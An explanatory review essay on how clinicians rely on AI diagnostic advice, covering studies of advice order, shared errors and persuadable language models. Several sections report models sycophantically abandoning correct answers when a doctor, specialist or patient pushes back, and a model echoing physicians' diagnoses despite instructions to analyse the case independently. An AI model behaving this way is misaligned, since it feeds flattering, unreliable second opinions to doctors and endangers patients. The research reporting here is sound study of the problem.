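Unanimous agreement among ten colleagues is less reliable than unanimous agreement among three because the more people look at an ordinary mole, the more likely it is that at least one will get it wrong and break the unanimity. Colleagues always agree on the wrong answer for the misleading moles, so these make up a larger share of unanimous cases as the group grows. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it can't be right about more than 88 moles in 100, however many colleagues vote.

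Doctors can acquire the same blind spots because they learn from the same textbooks, guidelines and teachers. One of the Singapore doctors found the AI more credible because the radiologists who approved of it had taught the clinic's doctors to read X-rays. The surgeon who trusted colleagues because their training was familiar reasoned similarly. Shared training is a fair reason to believe that a colleague is competent, but also a reason to expect her to miss what the doctor misses. A colleague from another specialty, or one who has examined the patient and not just read the notes, may therefore be more useful to ask.

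An AI trained on doctors' opinions can repeat their mistakes. Suppose one AI learned to classify moles from dermatologists' opinions and another from laboratory results. The first will probably classify the 12 misleading melanomas as harmless, as the dermatologists did, so its agreement with them adds almost no evidence. The second may classify them correctly, but a doctor who follows the majority will then overrule it.

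The sepsis systems are in between, because they can depart from what most doctors did but can learn only from treatments those doctors gave. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, the peers' doses and the AI's came from the same database of Boston patients. In the study of 25 fellows, the counts of doctors' choices and the AI's recommendation both summarized the same 100 patients. If those 100 were a poor match for the patient being treated, both would mislead the doctor. The recommendations of the model tested with 228 physicians had matched past doctors' decisions 67.6% of the time for fluids and 90.5% for vasopressors. Because such a model nearly always agrees with common practice about vasopressors, its agreement is weak evidence that common practice is right for a particular patient.

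Opinions also stop being independent when one adviser has seen another's answer. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, found that all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 3% of sampled cases when the AI had not seen them and in 48% when it had. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that the clinician's seniority also matters. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the clinician's answer in 3.5% of cases when the clinician was a medical student and in 14.4% when they were a specialist in the field. GPT-4o's rate rose similarly, from 2.0% to 12.8%, while Qwen3.7-plus's rose only from 3.1% to 5.8%.

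Suppose a consultant writes "probable pneumonia" in a patient's notes, and a language model that has read the notes also suggests pneumonia. A junior doctor on the night shift agrees, partly because the consultant and the AI do. The record now contains three matching opinions, all of which may rest on the consultant's first impression. The next doctor can't tell whether they do unless the record also shows what each had seen before giving an opinion.

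A hospital could measure part of this overlap by having its doctors and the AI separately read the same past cases, all with a confirmed yes-or-no diagnosis. If two doctors are each right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong on roughly 4 cases in 1,000. If all three are wrong on 40 instead, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

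## Doctors who followed wrong advice

A junior doctor who agrees with a diagnosis because a consultant and an AI have already given it is taking her opinion from the advice, rather than weighing the advice against an opinion of her own. Doctors in several experiments accepted wrong advice in much this way, and their decisions are the best evidence against the idea that clinicians trust only what they already believe.

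Researchers can test whether doctors accept advice only when it matches the answer they would have given anyway, even without knowing what the doctors thought beforehand. If they did, advice would never change their answers, and they would be right just as often with bad advice as with good.

### The same X-rays with good and bad advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions, chosen at random for each physician, were wrong, so the same X-ray came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others.

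| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | About 90% | About 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Physicians who accepted both wrong suggestions | 28% | 42% |
| Physicians who rejected both | 28% | 17% |

The acceptance rates in the first two rows follow from the study's published figures. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with good advice than with bad, and the other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points higher. If the doctors had accepted only advice that matched what they already believed, both gaps would have been zero.

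The survey probably encouraged agreement. Physicians could accept a suggestion with one click but had to write their own diagnosis if they rejected it, and they did all eight cases in 10 to 15 minutes for a raffle entry. The wrong suggestions also came with plausible supporting X-ray findings.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both wrong suggestions "susceptible". Two cases are too few to show that this type of physician exists. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, 25% would accept both and 25% neither, which is close to what happened.

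Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as AI advice, while the other physicians showed no clear preference. The label made no significant difference to how often radiologists or the other physicians got the diagnosis right, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice didn't protect them from mistakes in the advice.

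A newer randomised study of internal medicine faculty had a similar result. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), physicians rated consultation advice equally highly, and adopted it at nearly identical rates, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist. This is evidence against a special distrust of AI, but the physicians could still have been trusting advice selectively. If they judged every recommendation by whether it matched their own view, they would also respond the same way to both sources.

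### An AI's labels against 60 patients' outcomes

Physicians in the X-ray study never learned which advice was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would abandon an AI's advice once their patients' outcomes contradicted it.

Researchers recruited 241 physicians online and excluded those who failed a control question, which left 223, with 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had labelled 30 patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with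 the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Share of patients treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
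| First experiment, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second experiment, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The effect sizes were 0.91 and 0.95 for treatment and 0.70 and 0.69 for the ratings. These are values of Cohen's d, which here is the average gap between the two groups of patients divided by how much that gap varied among physicians. If the gaps followed a bell curve, a d of 0.7 would mean that about three in four physicians rated the drug higher for the "highly sensitive" patients.

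The labels would have harmed real patients. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 34 of the 60 patients would have recovered, compared with 42 if the physician had treated everyone. Most of the difference would have been among patients labeled "less sensitive".

The physicians' mistake in the first experiment is partly excusable. On average they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little evidence of how those patients would do without the drug. Where they left more patients untreated, their average rating was almost exactly right.

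That defence fails in the second experiment. The average physician gave the drug to about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and withheld it from 19, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. Comparing the groups would have shown that the drug did nothing, but the average rating was still 47.

Not all of this can be attributed to the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. No group in the experiment worked without labels, so it can't show how highly physicians would have rated the drug unaided. The labels clearly did produce the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. The effect was not specific to AI or to doctors. In an earlier version of the task, the same team found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, without presenting the classification as an AI's.

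The treatment rates also overstate how stubborn the physicians were. The rates are averages over all 60 patients, including the first few, when a physician had only the label to judge by. The effectiveness ratings are better evidence because physicians gave them after seeing every outcome.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease. Doctors learn to work within established classifications rather than overturn them because of a few patients, and nobody had told these physicians whether the AI was validated or experimental. But the last question was about how well the drug had worked, not whether to respect a protocol.

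In the first experiment, physicians also rated the AI's reliability after treating all 60 patients. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint, even though the AI's labels had no predictive value. Physicians who rated it more reliable didn't follow its labels noticeably more than the others did.

### Less trust in wrong advice, but half of it accepted

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) also found a mismatch between trust ratings and decisions, but a different one. In this pilot study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged 21 short written cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, then learned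 whether it was right and won or lost points.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). The rejections include 50 cases in which they recorded no decision within a 45-second limit. Excluding those cases, they accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the right ones, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They made the correct choice in 66% of cases, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been correct in 52%.

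Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that this lower trust may not match how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. The mismatch may be smaller than it seems. For a typical nurse on an easier case, their model estimates trust at about 4.8 for right recommendations and 4.0 for wrong ones. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, accepting about half of the wrong recommendations is roughly what one would expect. Participants also decided whether to accept each recommendation before rating their trust on the same screen, so some may have chosen ratings to justify their decisions.

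Feedback didn't obviously make them more careful. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. They accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, when they already knew the AI made mistakes. Each case had only one recommendation, so the later wrong ones may have been more plausible, and the study can't separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of the case, as the X-ray study could.

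The sample limits how far the results apply to doctors. Nurses contribute to assessment and triage but don't usually make the diagnosis, and the researchers say they weren't testing anyone's ability to diagnose.

### Advice that supplies the opinion

What the clinicians had decided before they saw the advice explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the experiments in which clinicians favoured advice that matched their own view.

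| Study | When the advice appeared | Recorded an initial judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | With the X-ray | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | Before each treatment decision | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | With the written case | No |

Without an initial judgement, nobody can tell whether a clinician who accepted wrong advice had changed her mind, had made the same mistake already, or had no opinion until she read it. Leaving the last possibility aside for a moment, and assuming that she never drops an answer the AI supports, the share of wrong advice she accepts is

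acceptance = e + (1 − e) × s

where *e* is the share of cases in which she would have made the same mistake alone, and *s* is how often the advice changes her answer in the rest. Several very different clinicians would accept 50% of wrong advice:

| Would have made the same mistake alone (e) | Changes her answer in the other cases (s) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% |

The clinician in the last row never defers to the AI. Choudhury and colleagues' 50% figure doesn't rule her out, because their study had no group that judged the cases without advice. The X-ray results do show that she isn't a typical physician, since she would have scored the same with good and bad advice.

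In the drug experiments, the physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease, so the AI's label was their starting opinion. Vinas and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias then reinforced it. Physicians gave the drug mainly where they expected it to work, and so saw more recoveries after treatment in the group the AI had favoured. If so, a doctor first over-relies on the AI by adopting its opinion, and confirmation bias then leads her to protect that opinion from the evidence as she would her own. Gaube and colleagues similarly propose that a suggested diagnosis prompts physicians reading X-rays to look for features that fit it. Neither study tracked where physicians looked or what they were thinking, so both explanations remain plausible guesses.

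Clinicians can still change their minds after making an initial judgement. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared clinicians' first and final diagnoses in 1,300 readings of ear images. The AI disagreed with the first diagnosis in 499 readings, and clinicians adopted its answer in 395 of those (79%). That is well above the 52% and 55% in the melanoma and ear infection studies.

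Of the 395 adopted answers, 379 were right. But clinicians also gave up 13 correct diagnoses when the AI disagreed with them. The published counts imply that they had been right at first in between 32 and 46 of these disagreements, so they lost between 28% and 41% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. They also changed another 33 correct diagnoses to wrong ones even though the AI had agreed with them, perhaps because of the same inconsistency between readings that affected the melanoma study.

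Clinicians can therefore trust AI advice selectively and still over-rely on it. The police officers trusted unexpected advice less than expected advice, but on average they still trusted it. Similarly, clinicians can discount advice that contradicts them and still follow it half the time. Discounting gives them some protection when they already have the right answer, but none when they have made the same mistake as the AI or have no answer yet. Even doctors who already had a dose in mind let a few unsafe doses through in the intensive-care simulation.

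Clinicians may resist AI advice more in hospitals than in experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of AI in use, one on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and one on emergency triage. In both, clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change. A doctor who has examined the patient usually has an opinion before opening the software, unlike someone reading a vignette with the AI's answer beside it.

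### Does expertise protect doctors?

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Experts had a lower opinion of the AI than non-experts did in four of the five studies that compared attitudes, and agreed with it less often in five of ten. In two studies, including the X-ray study, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians' trust may be naturally appropriate at the group level, because those with the least to gain from AI also trust it least.

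On the X-rays, radiologists accepted less of the wrong advice than the other physicians did, but more of the right advice. Their training seems to have helped them judge the suggestions, since general distrust of the AI would have led them to accept less of both. They still accepted half of the wrong suggestions.

In the ear-image study, seniority made clinicians more resistant without making their resistance reliable:

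| | Otology professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Right after rejecting it | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors overrode the AI most often and were wrong in more than half of those cases. They were no better than the senior residents at choosing when to override it, though the numbers are small.

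Training in AI doesn't reliably protect doctors either. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six AI suggestions. In one case, the patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, but the AI suggested a different disease and cited a muscle test that the physicians had not been shown.

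Physicians with the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 23 points per case. The effect of reading a flawed suggestion may be larger, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. As Bihorac notes, everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

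### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help doctors spot bad advice by exposing the bad reasoning behind it. Jackson and colleagues' review included 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In some experiments, explanations lowered clinicians' trust in wrong advice, but in three others they made wrong advice more damaging. Counting studies can't settle which results are right, because it treats small and large studies alike.

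Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help. A doctor who sees the highlighted area still has to work out whether it supports the diagnosis, which is the judgement she needed help with.

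### Difficulty and confidence

Doctors may also follow bad advice because the case is hard or because they feel unsure. The X-ray study gives the cleanest evidence on difficulty because the advice shown with each image was assigned at random. The difference in results between good and bad advice was especially large for two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Doctors scored poorly on another hard image with either kind of advice. Advice may matter most when a doctor would probably miss a problem alone but can see it once someone points it out. This is tentative, since the study used only eight images.

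Choudhury and colleagues asked participants how hard each case would be to diagnose without AI. Participants trusted recommendations about half a point less on cases they found harder, which doesn't fit the idea that doctors rely more on AI when they are struggling. They also distinguished less between right and wrong recommendations on those cases. But they could see the AI's diagnosis when they rated the difficulty, so a wrong diagnosis that didn't fit the symptoms could have both made an easy case seem hard and lowered trust.

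Choudhury and colleagues' measure of self-confidence is even less useful for this purpose. They asked participants whether they felt "positive and energized about life" and kept trying after others gave up, but not whether they thought they had the diagnosis right. More confident participants were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, as were those with over ten years' experience. Both findings come from an exploratory analysis of 68 people, so the researchers treat them as ideas for further research.

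Confidence in a particular diagnosis looks more promising. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's. Physicians in the X-ray study were also less sure of their wrong diagnoses, so they may have had some doubt about the bad advice even as they accepted it. But they rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so the difference could also come from good advice raising their confidence or bad advice lowering it.

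None of these experiments can fully separate expertise, confidence and difficulty, because an experienced radiologist finds an X-ray easier to read, feels surer about it and is more often right. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same cases to clinicians with different levels of experience and record each clinician's diagnosis and confidence before showing the advice. But asking for a diagnosis first may change how clinicians respond to the advice, because they then have a position to defend.

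## Who speaks first, the doctor or the AI

A doctor who records her diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, but she may defend her own simply because it is hers. If she sees the AI's answer first, she has no diagnosis of her own to defend, so she may accept a correct one that she would have missed or a wrong one that she would have avoided. Whoever sets up the software decides the order, and several teams have tested how much it matters.

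### Committing first on X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight had to record all their answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised only about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. Doctors in the ear infection and melanoma studies also answered first, but they switched in about half of their disagreements with the AI. To explain the radiologists' reluctance, Fogliato and colleagues point to the mental effort of reopening a finished analysis, which must be greater with 33 answers per image. The radiologists also had some reason to keep their answers,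 because only 52% of the findings that the AI flagged as present were really there.

The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle if it put the probability at 60% or more. Findings just above and just below that line are almost equally likely to be real, so if radiologists report those just above it much more often, that suggests the triangle influenced them. The reporting rate jumped at 60% by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the doctor-first group. The triangle can't explain most of the 11 points, because the doctor-first radiologists had given nearly all of their final answers before they saw it. Its effect on the AI-first group is therefore probably nearer 13 points than 24.

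The AI-first group followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, when the AI was right, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the doctor-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time and the doctor-first group 66%. With so few radiologists, differences of this size could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group, 90% for the doctor-first group, and 94% for the AI alone.

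Committing first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about three minutes per image. But the doctor-first radiologists found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

### Photographs of skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the order of advice on many more people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. DHInsights' trade-press article on the published version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main accuracy figures as the preprint.

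In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless, with an AI that was right on ten of them. In the other, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 skin photographs and named up to three likely diagnoses for each, which could be any skin disease. On average, the AI was right on nine or ten of the photographs.

The researchers randomly varied what came with the AI's answer: only its confidence, a heat map of the image, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. They also randomised whether participants first answered before or after seeing the advice. Doctor-first (or lay-first) participants answered, saw the advice and answered again. AI-first participants saw the advice with the photograph and answered, then answered again with the advice hidden.

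Wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and by 21.1 points when they also read a language model's explanation. Right advice raised it by 8.6 and 13.4 points, respectively.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to an AI's errors, but the task was too hard to show this. Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had very few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times, so the accuracy figures can't show how often this happened. They do suggest that physicians kept most of the few correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted.

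### Did seeing the AI first make people more deferential?

Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if their final answers were wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of deferential participants was when the AI went first than when it went second, after adjustment for age, experience and similar factors.

| What came with the AI's answer | Lay people | p | Physicians | p |
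|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 9.7 | 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.98 |
| Similar photographs | 9.8 | 0.07 | 9.0 | 0.41 |
| Heat map | 9.9 | 0.08 | 9.9 | 0.20 |
| Written explanation | 7.4 | 0.17 | 12.1 | 0.15 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, but the four for lay people are so similar that together they are stronger evidence than any one alone. Their average increase is about 9 points, with a standard error of about 3 if the groups are independent, so seeing the AI's advice first probably did make lay people more deferential.

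The evidence on physicians is much weaker. Before adjustment, the increase with written explanations was 19 percentage points, the largest in the study. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

The label "deferential" also fits the physicians badly. Each of them saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, and counted as deferential if they got all of those wrong too. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 69% to 78% chance of doing so. For a lay person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time, the chance of getting both photographs wrong would be only about 9%.

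Columbia DBMI's own account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, overstates these results. It describes clinicians who saw the AI first as "noticeably more likely to defer to it", but in the preprint's supplementary analysis the difference among physicians was not significant.

Final accuracy hardly depended on the order. Lay people who answered before seeing the AI's advice ended 0.5 points higher than those who saw it first. Physicians who answered first ended 2 points lower than those who saw the advice first, but the data are compatible with anything from 9 points lower to 5 points higher.

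One result does suggest that people adopt an AI's answer as their own. When the software hid the advice and asked the AI-first participants to think again, their accuracy changed by no more than about two points. But they had seen the advice only moments before, so they may simply have remembered it.

### A language model as first or second opinion

The dog and skin experiments used software that classifies images. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used a conversational model, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, to compare the two orders. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. Two other physicians scored the answers without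 knowing which group they came from.

The 27 AI-first physicians pasted the case into the model and read its analysis before answering. The 43 doctor-first physicians answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the case together with their answers. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently, then compare its conclusions with the physician's and comment on each diagnosis. The physicians could question the model before keeping or revising their answers.

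| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the model's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The 75% is the doctor-first physicians' score before they saw the model's answers, so part of their rise to 82% may come from taking a second look at the case.

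When the model is better than the physicians, any order that makes them follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the danger of going second, which depends on what physicians do when the model is wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the model's answers. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's analysis and fell in 12.

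### The model had read the physicians' answers

The doctor-first order protected the physicians from the model's influence but let their answers influence the model. Everett and colleagues noticed this in the transcripts and checked 29 cases from each group. The model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had read them, compared with 3% when it hadn't. The 3% comes from comparing the same physicians' diagnoses with lists the model produced for the AI-first group. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of cases when the model had read the physician's answers and 24% when it hadn't.

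The instructions had told the model to finish its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". That evidently wasn't enough.

The check came after the trial and covered only two of the six cases. It measured overlap, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the model repeated a physician's wrong diagnosis. But a physician who sees all three of her diagnoses in the model's list will naturally take this as independent support, when the model may only be repeating what she typed.

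A conversational model's answer depends on everything in the conversation, including the doctor's opinion. An image classifier's only input is the image, so the radiologists' AI gave the same output whatever they had concluded.

### How readily models give way

*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, from August 2026, measured how often a model changes its answer after a physician contradicts it. The researchers used 308 exam-style questions with five options each. GPT-4o answered a question, then received a message saying that it was wrong and that another option was right. Some messages gave no reasons. Others included a paragraph of clinical reasoning, which was the question bank's explanation if the physician's answer was right, or a plausible argument GPT-4o had written in advance if it was wrong.

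| Physician's message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Reasons | 93.5% | 31.2% |
| Reasons and a claim of professional authority | 97.8% | 38.7% |

GPT-4o accepted valid reasoning three times as often as fabricated reasoning, so it could partly tell them apart. But it still abandoned nearly a third of its correct answers when given arguments for a wrong one. Real doctors' notes may persuade a model less, since a hurried entry is rarely as polished as a textbook explanation or an argument written to convince.

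The number of doctors also mattered. GPT-4o abandoned 1.4% of its correct answers when one doctor named a different option without giving reasons, and 22.0% when three doctors did. A patient's record that already contains several matching opinions could have a similar effect.

The rates for valid and fabricated reasoning apply only to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The paper also tested two models from 2026, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5, with other forms of persuasion. A clinician's seniority influenced both models even when the clinician was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the same wrong answer as a specialist in 14.9% of cases and the same wrong answer as a medical student in 5.6%, though it would have made some of these errors anyway.

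Claude Sonnet 5 deferred to the physician more often when the researchers told it that the physician had been right about nine earlier cases and that it had been wrong about all nine. With this history, it abandoned 11.1% of its right answers, compared with 1.6% without it, and corrected 69.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 32.2%. Deferring to someone with a perfect record is reasonable, but the model had no way to check the claim.

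### Why a persuadable model is a poor second opinion

A model that defers to a doctor doesn't necessarily become less accurate. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 patients in 100 and an AI is right about 90, with independent errors and only two possible diagnoses. The AI is a language model that reads her reasoning and switches to her diagnosis as often as GPT-4o did, in 93.5% of disagreements where she is right and 31.2% of those where she is wrong.

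| Per 100 patients | Model hasn't read her opinion | Model has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 79.5 |
| Only the model right | 18 | 12.4 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 0.5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 7.6 |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 91.9% |

Reading the doctor's opinion makes the model slightly more accurate, because it accepts more good corrections than bad ones. Training models never to change their answers would eliminate this benefit. The persuasion researchers also conclude that making AI harder to persuade isn't the solution.

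The model has become a worse check on the doctor, however. She is wrong about 20 patients, and its diagnosis now differs from hers for about 12.4 of them instead of 18. When the two agree, they are now wrong 8.7% of the time, up from 2.7%. If she settled every disagreement correctly, her accuracy would be 98% with the model that hadn't read her opinion and only 92.4% with the one that had.

### Tests on newer models

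Most tests of newer models have used pressure from patients or a mix of people, rather than from doctors alone. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 invented cases. Nine characters, some of them authority figures, then challenged correct treatment recommendations. The researchers classed 7.1% of the responses as sycophantic, meaning the model gave way under pressure.

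*The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) found higher rates when a patient pressed a mistaken belief for three turns. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when it closely resembled the correct one. The second figure is more worrying for clinical use because doctors' mistakes are usually plausible alternatives too.

Counting only outright agreement can also miss part of the effect. In the conversations about closely similar diagnoses, GPT-5.6 Luna switched to the diagnosis the patient suggested in 15.7% of cases but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. So in about a quarter of these conversations, it moved to a third diagnosis. A doctor who saw only the final answer would think the model had independently reached a different diagnosis from hers.

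Better reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested the Qwen-3 and Llama-3 families and found that larger models resisted better, but models trained to reason at length often justified the wrong suggestion when it came with authority. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) found that models changed their answers more easily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. Rates from exam questions, such as those for GPT-4o, may therefore overstate how often a model would give way in a difficult real case.

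These percentages can't be ranked because the tests differ in who applied the pressure, how hard and for how long. They do show that models from years other than 2024 also give in to pressure.

### Hiding the doctor's answer from the model

In Everett and colleagues' trial, only the opinion given first was formed independently of the other. Physicians in the AI-first group read the AI's answer before forming their own, while in the doctor-first group the physicians' opinions shaped the AI's answer.

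Software can keep the doctor's and the model's judgments independent. The model analyses the case before the doctor enters an opinion, and the software hides the result until she has recorded her diagnosis. The radiologists who committed to an answer first worked this way with their image classifier, but Everett and colleagues didn't test this arrangement with a language model. A few of their doctor-first physicians came close by accident, when they pasted in the case and forgot to include their answers.

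After the system has stored the doctor's and the model's first answers, the model can read her reasoning and comment on it, as in the trial. If the screen keeps the model's first answer next to its revised one, the doctor can see whether the model agreed with her from the start, which is much better evidence than agreement after it has read her reasoning.

Hiding the doctor's diagnosis from the model is harder when the model works from the medical record. "Probable pneumonia" may appear in the referral letter, the X-ray request and yesterday's notes. A system could remove such statements and keep only symptoms, measurements and test results. Even then, the doctor's choice of tests can reveal what she suspected, and a description such as "looks septic" mixes observation with diagnosis. Removing too much would deprive the model of useful facts.

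Changing the input still looks more promising than telling the model to ignore part of it. That instruction failed in Everett and colleagues' trial, and *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) describes a similar failure with patients' accounts of their illness. Language models were less accurate when patients described their symptoms in their own words than when the same facts appeared in a clinician's style. Telling a model to disregard the patient's way of speaking could do little, but the same model reasoned better after rewriting the account in a clinician's style. That experiment concerned style, not a doctor's opinion, so it supports changing the input only by analogy.

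### Shared errors in either order

Answering first gives a doctor some protection when she is right and the AI is wrong, because she already has a correct diagnosis to hold on to. Seeing the AI's answer first helps more when the AI is right and she would have been wrong, because she can accept its answer without having to give up her own. Which order is better for patients therefore depends on how often each case arises, which depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI are.

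Neither order helps when the doctor and the AI would reach the same wrong diagnosis. If the doctor answers first, the AI's answer matches hers and she has no reason to look again. If the AI answers first, she sees the diagnosis she was inclined to make anyway. If each answers without seeing the other's opinion, neither can lead the other into an error, but both can still be misled by the same shadow on a scan or unusual symptom.

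In the dog X-ray study, the doctor-first radiologists rarely reconsidered an answer when the AI agreed with it. They revised 70 answers, 65 of which the AI had contradicted. The other five were among more than 9,000 answers on which they and the AI agreed. Most of those answers were no doubt right, since most findings were absent and nobody had suspected them. But when a radiologist and the AI missed the same abnormality, she saw nothing on the screen to make her reconsider.

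If the doctor answers first, the hospital at least has a record of what she thought. If it later learns the correct diagnosis, it can count the errors she and the AI shared.

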